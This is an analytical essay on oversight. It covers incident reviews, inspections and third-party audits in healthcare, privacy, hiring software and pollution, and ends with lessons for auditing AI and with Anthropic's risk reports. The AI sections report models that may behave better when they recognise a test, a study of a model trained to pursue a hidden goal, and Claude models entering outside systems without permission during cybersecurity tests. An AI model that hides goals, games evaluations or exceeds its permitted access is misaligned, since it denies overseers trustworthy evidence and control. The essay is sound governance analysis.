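The triggers caused different problems. One trust had to write 44 reports on pressure ulcers (bedsores) in a year, and the same five or six causes kept appearing. A member of its governance team asked why clinicians should leave their patients to write a report on something the trust already knew. But a sudden rise in falls on one ward might not trigger an investigation if nobody was badly hurt. Harm depends partly on luck, so its severity is a poor guide to which mistakes are worth studying. This also matters for anyone setting triggers for AI incident reviews.

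Many investigators did the work on top of a full-time job, and some had no training. Families often had only a small part in the investigation and saw little before the final report. Trusts had more recommendations than they could carry out. One senior manager remembered a list of 20 actions in women's and children's services, many of which nobody was acting on.

The framework's official principles included involving families and looking for weaknesses in the whole system. But commissioners and inspectors could measure lateness much more easily than learning, and trusts concentrated on what those bodies measured, as Holmström and Milgrom's model of divided effort would predict.

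Mesinioti and colleagues interviewed staff in 2023 and 2024, when the NHS was already replacing the framework, so staff may have been more willing to criticise it. NHS England, which runs the service, had also dropped the 60-day deadline at the start of the pandemic and did not bring it back, according to its *Serious Incident framework*. Either staff were remembering earlier years, or trusts and inspectors kept treating the deadline as binding after it was dropped.

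### A framework with fewer rules

NHS England published a replacement, the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, in August 2022 and expected trusts to finish adopting it by autumn 2023. The framework abolishes the category of "serious incident" and its threshold. Each trust now studies its own pattern of incidents, decides where it has most to learn, and publishes a plan for how it will respond.

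Some investigations remain compulsory, such as those into deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. For a familiar problem like pressure ulcers, a trust can record the incident and talk to the patient without investigating if it is already working on the known causes or managing the risk properly. It must also check whether its safety measures work.

Trusts also no longer need outside sign-off for each report. Instead, integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan and fund care, are supposed to assess how well a trust's whole system for responding to incidents works. England has in effect moved from fixed triggers to management-based regulation. Trusts can now focus on the incidents they would learn most from, but they can also more easily avoid incidents they would rather not examine.

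The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who handles complaints that the NHS in England has not resolved, saw this risk. The ombudsman's report *Broken trust* recommended that the boards watch closely for harmful effects of the new flexibility and pay special attention to how often trusts with poor ratings for safety and leadership chose something other than an investigation.

### Better reports and mostly weak actions

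The most direct comparison of the two frameworks comes from one large mental health trust. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared a random sample of seven of the 28 reports from the last year of the old framework with all seven from a year under the new one. They scored each report's quality and sorted the proposed actions by strength. Administrative controls, such as training and policy updates, are the weakest. Design controls, which put a barrier between people and the hazard, are stronger, and the strongest actions remove or replace the hazard.

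| | Old framework | New framework |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations completed in the year | 28 | 7 |
| Average quality score, out of 2 | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Actions proposed in the seven reports | 57 | 136 |
| Administrative controls | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |
| Design controls | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Removing or replacing the hazard | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

Investigators involved families much more and paid more attention to the wider system. But the scoring tool's criteria match the new framework's requirements, so some of the improvement in quality scores was almost guaranteed. The better reports also did not lead to stronger actions. In both periods, the most common recommendation was to remind staff of a policy or standard they were already supposed to follow. The new reports averaged 19 actions each, up from eight, which is a lot for a busy service to carry out.

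The trust may have produced fewer strong actions overall. The seven old reports contained ten actions stronger than administrative controls. If the other 21 old reports were similar, the trust proposed about 40 such actions in the last year of the old framework and 15 in the year under the new one. Some of the 40 may have repeated each other, and the trust could have found good fixes through shorter reviews that Challinor and colleagues did not count. Seven reports are a small sample, and the new reports all concerned homicides and other non-accidental deaths, while the old ones covered a wider range of incidents. Strong controls are also harder to find in mental health care, where the danger often depends on a patient's state of mind rather than on a machine or a drug.

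National evidence is also mixed. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems across the health service, reviewed the new framework in October 2025. Its *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift* describes how staff welcomed the framework and liked being able to choose how to respond to an incident. They often chose an after-action review, a short team discussion of what happened, for incidents that would once have triggered a full investigation.

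That may be a sensible saving or a loss of depth, depending on the incident. HSSIB also called for more oversight because trusts were not all applying the framework in the same way. When several organisations had treated a patient, the integrated care boards could not always provide the help a joint investigation needed, and the investigation often covered only one part of the patient's care.

The government-funded Response Study, which produced the interviews by Mesinioti and colleagues, was due to finish evaluating the new framework in May 2026, according to the law firm Weightmans. Neither the comparison at the mental health trust nor HSSIB's review measured whether fewer patients come to harm.

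### Executives on the ward

Hospital executives can also learn about problems by visiting wards. Thousands of hospitals have adopted regular visits in which senior managers watch staff work and ask what worries them. The idea came from the technology company Hewlett-Packard, where people called it "management by walking around".

In *The evolving literature on safety WalkRounds*, Singer and Tucker (2014) reviewed 43 early studies of executive visits and found that 33 reported benefits. But most of these described one or a few hospitals that had chosen to hold the visits, so they had the same weakness as the early research on banks' risk committees. In one programme, only two of seven hospitals kept the visits going properly, and the researchers reported improved staff attitudes at those two. An earlier randomised trial at a single hospital found no overall difference in what staff thought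 about safety.

Tucker and Singer ran a much larger trial. They started with 92 randomly selected American hospitals and randomly chose 24 of them for an 18-month programme that began in January 2005. Four senior managers from each hospital, such as the chief executive and the chief nursing officer, each spent 30 minutes to two hours observing the same area, such as an intensive care unit. They also held an open meeting with its staff. Managers and staff then met to go through the problems, decide what to do and assign responsibility. The cycle took about three months, and then the managers moved to another area.

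Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. In the areas with visits, the average fell from 3.78 to 3.69, while in the comparison hospitals it stayed at about 3.8. After adjusting for factors such as hospital size and low starting scores, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme lowered ratings by 0.17 points. This effect is small, and the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about twice that size. They left out four hospitals that did not complete the programme, two of which had lost much of their senior management. Even with these caveats, the study did not find the clear improvement that executives and regulators would have expected.

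Executives or their colleagues visited 91% of the areas. Staff in a typical area raised 19 problems, and the hospital acted on 11 of them. Tucker and Singer suspect that the visits raised hopes that managers then failed to meet. A safety officer at one hospital said of the staff that "if they don’t see resolutions, then it becomes a bone of contention".

Some cases fit this explanation. In one emergency department, a manager spent an entire staff meeting ranking the problems by priority, and the department solved none of them. Its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. Another emergency department listed "educate staff" as the solution to nine problems, and its rating fell from 2.9 to 1.9. On one ward, the room for preparing medicines was too small for two nurses to use at once, so managers moved the work to a larger room. The ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. But Tucker and Singer chose these examples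 from the areas with the largest changes, and only a handful of nurses answered for each area, so chance could account for some of the swings.

The statistics only partly support the explanation. Ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones, and where executives took responsibility for more of the problems. But neither the overall share of problems a hospital acted on nor the quality of its solutions, as judged by ten nurses from outside the study, made a significant difference. The hospitals chose which problems to solve and who would be responsible, so these patterns could reflect other differences between hospitals. Nurses may respond mainly to quick, visible repairs and to an executive who comes back with an answer.

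A programme that nurses like does not necessarily protect patients. Tucker and Singer had to rely on nurses' opinions because the hospitals would not share their incident records, and later public data on patients' outcomes showed no significant relationship with the programme. Singer and Tucker's review found that visits mostly bring up problems with equipment and buildings, and less often the communication failures that contribute to many medical errors. Repairs are worthwhile, but executives can make them without hearing about a surgeon who ignores warnings. In a study of three hospitals, the safety checklists that executives used on their visits covered only 47% of the dangers that nurses described in group discussions.

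A regulator could easily require executives to visit each ward every quarter, and could check the executives' diaries for proof. On this evidence, such a rule could leave staff slightly more cynical. Requiring executives to tell staff what they had fixed, and why they had not fixed the rest, would address the more likely cause of the disappointment, although nobody tested that requirement separately in the trial.

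### Fewer deaths during inspections

Joint Commission inspectors visit American hospitals unannounced. Hospitals fear losing their accreditation, so many quickly alert their staff and hold training sessions when inspectors arrive. But a pass does little to identify the good hospitals, because more than 98% pass, according to Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*.

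Unannounced inspections seem to improve care while they last. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared patients admitted during inspections with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Their data covered 1.7 million patients at 1,984 hospitals, all on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. That is about one fewer death per 550 patients.

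The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The estimate is imprecise, and the adjusted reduction could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.74 percentage points. But the comparison is a good one. Hospitals did not choose the inspection dates and the number of admissions did not change significantly, so patients who arrived during an inspection should have been about as ill as those who came a week earlier.

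Barnett and colleagues could not identify what staff did differently. Jena suggested that staff may have concentrated better, since interruptions are common in hospitals, and that reducing distractions could help patients year-round. Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car (Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* quotes both researchers).

If greater care caused the drop in deaths, hospitals can do better with much the same staff and equipment. Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if they kept up the same vigilance all year. That is probably optimistic, because people can make an effort for a week that they could not sustain for a year. More frequent surprise visits might spread the benefit, but staff could get used to them and stop reacting.

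The result also shows a limit of inspection as a back-check. Unannounced inspections prevent a hospital from preparing weeks ahead, but once inspectors arrive, they see better care than patients usually get. To learn about an ordinary week, a regulator needs information that doesn't depend on a visit. Barnett and colleagues could detect the difference only because Medicare's records covered deaths among patients admitted in weeks with and without inspections.

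## Outside audits: Facebook, New York hiring software and factories in Gujarat

Inspectors are expensive, so regulators often order companies to hire outside auditors instead. The auditor should give the regulator an independent view of what happens inside the company. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, as listed companies do when they have their financial controls attested. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to be lenient. An auditor approved Facebook's privacy controls for a period when a political consultancy was collecting data on millions of users. In New York, few employers published the audits of hiring software that a city law requires. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors regularly invented pollution readings, and a randomised trial tested how to stop them.

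### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law. The FTC alleged that Facebook had let outside apps collect information that users had restricted to a limited audience. The order became final in 2012 and required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. The FTC was responsible for approving and monitoring the process, according to the Daily Herald.

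PwC's 2017 report covered the two years to 11 February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request (EPIC, 2018). By then the public knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The collection ran from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, so it overlapped with two of PwC's assessment periods. Facebook had known about it since 2015.

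PwC's opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", according to the text in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. In an assessment of this kind, managers describe the company's programme and controls, and the assessor checks whether those controls operate as described. Suppose managers list a rule that developers must accept Facebook's data policy before getting access to users' information. An assessor could sample 50 developers, confirm that all 50 had accepted the policy, and pass the control without learning what any of them did with the data.

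Cambridge Analytica's data came from a personality quiz. People who took it also gave the quiz's maker access to their friends' information, which Facebook allowed apps to collect at the time. Many of Facebook's controls could therefore have worked as described while the data left the company. When Facebook found out, it asked the quiz's maker and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data. Both provided certifications, which Facebook did not check. In 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed.

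William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap". PwC reached a very different conclusion in June 2019. It could not finish that year's assessment, but wrote that it would have found the controls "not operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. Facebook's controls may have worsened, but PwC also had much more reason to look hard, since the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating.

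### The 2019 order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the first order. It also accepted much stricter routines, which a court approved in April 2020. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify every quarter that the company complies, as MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* explains. An independent privacy committee of the board limits his control over privacy decisions. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document what it decides to do about them.

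The order also addressed the weakness in PwC's assessments. According to the FTC (2019), the assessor must now rely mainly on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing instead of managers' assertions, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook still selects the assessor, and it picked the consulting firm Protiviti, which FTC staff approved.

Protiviti's first report, in July 2021, covered about six months. Protiviti found the foundations of a privacy programme in place but concluded that "substantial additional work" was necessary. This should be compared cautiously with PwC's 2017 opinion, because the new order demanded more and the programme was only months old. But Protiviti, which had to do its own testing, gave the regulator far more to act on than PwC had.

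The FTC did not act until May 2023. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relied heavily on Protiviti's findings to allege that the company, by then renamed Meta, had failed to run an effective privacy programme. The weaknesses included Meta's oversight of outside developers, the area that had led to the previous case. The public version blacks out nearly all the details, so outsiders cannot judge how serious each weakness was.

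The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled users. In 2018 the company promised to cut off an app's access to a person's private information if the person had not used the app for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it until 2020. Coding errors in Messenger Kids, a service for children under 13, let some children talk to contacts their parents had not approved. The published conclusions include no accusation that Zuckerberg signed a false certificate.

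The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also wanted to bar the company from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta could then no longer keep launching products while it was still fixing the problems an assessment had found. But the assessor would face enormous pressure, since one unfavourable letter could hold up every launch at one of the world's largest companies.

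By November 2026, more than five years after Protiviti's first report, the FTC still could not impose the changes it had based on that report, because Meta disputes its power to change the order. The FTC (2024) ruled that it had this power, but an appeals court then revived Meta's legal challenge (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026 the government asked a federal judge to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). Meta's lawyer has since argued that the judge's court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

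A state court has moved faster on the original Cambridge Analytica affair. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 43 million times, and a judge set the penalty at $25 billion (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). The jury found 26 wilful lies, some about the outside investigation of app developers that Facebook had promised after the scandal (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). Meta plans to appeal (Katz, 2026, *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica Privacy Case*).

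### New York's missing audits

Facebook could not deny that it owed the FTC an assessment, but employers in New York City largely decide for themselves whether they need an audit under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law covers automated tools that help choose people for jobs or promotions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool.

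The main calculation is an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the same share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit.

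Auditors have a lot of freedom in how they reach these figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as they disclose the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for a firm that sells software for these audits, collected audits done under the law for *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). They found problems with data reliability, the choice of metrics and the coverage of demographic groups.

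Most employers have published nothing. In *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell how many of the employers without a published audit, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the tool's score outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion. A company whose recruiters see a software ranking and also read the applications can decide that the ranking does not meet this test. An employer without a published audit may therefore use no such tool, use one that it considers outside the law, or be ignoring the law.

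A missing record is usually a bad sign, but it is much weaker evidence when most firms may not need one. Suppose one in ten law-abiding employers has to post an audit and does so, while no lawbreaker posts one. If an employer initially has a 50% chance of being law-abiding, finding no audit lowers that chance only to 47%.

The published audits are hard to interpret too. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The city could learn much more by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Inspectors could then challenge those reasons.

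The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The audit was in effect a back-check on the regulator. The 17 are only possible violations because the Comptroller's staff faced the same uncertainty about which employers the law covers.

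The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). He adds in his summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduces, that the department struggled most when employers had not disclosed their use of AI. Job applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

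### Invented readings in Gujarat

Most factories in Gujarat that were required to submit an audit did so, but the audits were unreliable. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and limited them to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

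*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

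Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
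- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to pay for real measurements.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

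A 20% chance of a back-check can be quite a strong deterrent for an auditor with many clients. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of escaping every back-check is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old system. The auditors there did not expect this, so the results show how they normally behaved. They reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles at these plants were above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks, presumably because auditors who invented numbers chose ones that looked compliant but not too good.

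The gap was also large across all the pollutants together, and the new system removed most of it:

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | According to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported far more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. These firms told the truth more often when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant and someone might check their work, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

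The trial cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised when they began.

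Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

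The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Honest audits gave these plants a strong reason to clean up, since the board was far more likely to punish them severely than plants slightly over the limit. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or ordered the plant's electricity cut off over 70% of the time. It did so in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under 1.5 times the limit.

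The reform's benefits probably exceeded its costs. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they made strong assumptions about the harm pollution causes. The trial lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### More inspections of the same kind

Many regulators would have tried something simpler, such as sending their own inspectors more often. The researchers tested this in a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time. They doubled the inspection rate at a random set of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

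In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the selected plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution limits. But the board was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, the plants it was most willing to punish. The programme would have looked successful in the records, even though the extra visits added few findings that mattered. A regulator who tracks the finding rate should therefore also record how serious the findings are.

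Normally, the board's inspectors chose which plants to visit. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those the inspectors expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections targeted by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The board still had poor information about which plants were dirty, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

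Random selection was useful for checking auditors in the audit trial because they could not know which readings were safe to invent. Random visits worked less well for finding the worst factories because inspectors already had some idea where to look. A regulator could sensibly use random checks to deter false reports and targeted inspections where it suspects serious problems.

### What carries over to AI audits

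The lesson about who chooses and pays auditors applies best to AI. Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market where the client hires them, and they knew of no market that worked differently. An AI regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. The fee would have to cover the cost of the work, because an auditor who cannot afford to test a model will probably rely on what the developer provides.

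Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year, all performing much the same standard measurements. Far fewer organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and an auditor may need months to learn how one company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields such as financial auditing, which would suit AI too. Even an auditor who takes no money from a developer can depend on it for access to unreleased models and internal records. This is a problem for outside reviewers such as METR, a nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The regulator would have to guarantee that access as well as control how auditors are paid.

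Back-checks only partly apply to AI. A college could repeat an auditor's reading ten days later with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. An outsider can similarly check some claims about an AI model, but usually not the most important ones.

| A developer's claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| The model scored 20% on a test of hacking skills | Rerun the test on the same model |
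| The safeguards block requests for help with weapons | Have a second team try to get past them |
| Senior staff saw the test results before the release | Compare dated records and interview the staff |
| The model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | No direct measurement is possible, so examine the evidence and the reasoning |

Even a repeatable test can mislead. Auditors in Gujarat booked their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls for the day and switch them off afterwards. Unannounced back-checks made that harder. An AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test, but rerunning the test would probably give the same result. An auditor would need records of how the model behaves with real users, which developers often have good privacy reasons not to share.

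Even when nobody can measure a risk directly, a regulator can measure how well auditors find problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. A regulator could use similar exercises to certify auditors and to decide how much access they need. An auditor who finds planted flaws might still miss real ones of a different kind, but the public has little reason to trust a clean report from an auditor who regularly misses planted flaws.

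## Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses most of the routines described so far in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Since February 2026 the policy has centred on a periodic risk report. In each report, the company explains how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, how likely it considers this, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Executives approve the report, directors receive it, and outsiders sometimes review it. The policy is voluntary, although some laws now require similar documents.

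Anthropic piloted the routine in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". They published the report with two reviews, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR, the nonprofit evaluator.

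### Who approves a report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the models available to the public and the riskiest models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed.

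Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff criticise it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to train or release models should change. They send the report and their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. They must include the internal criticism, so directors and trustees can see what staff found unconvincing.

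The board and the trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk". This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. It makes sense to require extra approval here, since any company in a race can say that its rivals would do the same thing anyway.

External review is required only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. The trust can declare that a report meets the second condition, but the first depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers.

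Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives have normally approved it. A reviewer can embarrass the company or influence its next decision but has no power to delay the current one. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

The policy includes several other routines:

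| Routine | How often | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing for the trust | "Regularly", with no fixed interval | Model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses |
| Noncompliance update for the board | Quarterly | Staff reports that the company may have broken the policy |
| Outside review of procedure | About once a year | Whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures |

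The quarterly update is well designed because it includes complaints that the company investigated and rejected. If the board saw only proven complaints, it could not tell whether managers were dismissing good ones. The annual outside review is narrower because the reviewer checks "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A report that misjudged the risk could therefore pass if every approval was in place.

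Employees provide another check, because at least 200 must receive the full report and can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, the full report went to all staff with ordinary security clearance. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the evidence was highly sensitive. Most staff now get a version with a few redactions, so fewer people can compare the public version with everything the company knows.

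### Late tests and tests that stopped working

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to test its models every three months. According to an October 2024 compliance review in the company's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the latest tests had finished three days late. Anthropic explained that the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a test does not understate what a skilled user could do with it. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

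The same review found a lapse that was probably more serious. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Without them, a dangerous model can look safe. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Anyone could have found the three-day delay by checking the dates, but finding the missing techniques required understanding the design of the tests. English hospital trusts had the same problem with their 60-day deadline.

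Six months was probably a better interval than three. According to the policy's change log, the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. But Anthropic had missed its own deadline before relaxing it, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company does this to improve its tests or for convenience.

More time does not help when the tests stop working. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that by August the company's best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

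The threshold has been hard to define as well as to test. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for its next risk report.

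### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, was the second under the new policy and ran to 186 pages. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misbehaviour across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. If the last claim is wrong, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

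This layout lets critics dispute one claim without disputing the whole report. Anthropic also lists ways it might be mistaken. For example, its models may recognise that they are being tested more often than it believes.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, in some of which Claude models had entered real outside systems without permission (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four). Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Some senior staff had argued for each rating.

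The increase seems reasonable, since a company that has just been surprised should be less confident. But it also shows that the labels are only loosely tied to the evidence, because much the same argument could apparently support either one. Readers learned something about Anthropic's confidence from the change, but the policy does not require any particular action when a rating moves from "very low" to "low".

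Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, check a draft. The model could search internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft had misrepresented, left out or redacted without good reason. The review took 24 minutes. It called the misalignment section candid overall but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and that some tests had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was especially informative about its models' alignment.

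An Anthropic model is an odd choice of independent reviewer, as its review acknowledged. If it shared a flaw with the models under review, it might overlook or hide that flaw. But it had read internal material that few outsiders see, and staff could verify its specific complaints. Anthropic called the complaints fair and wrote that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. It still published on schedule, whereas in 2024 its teams had taken three extra days to improve their work.

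### Eleven months without biological filters

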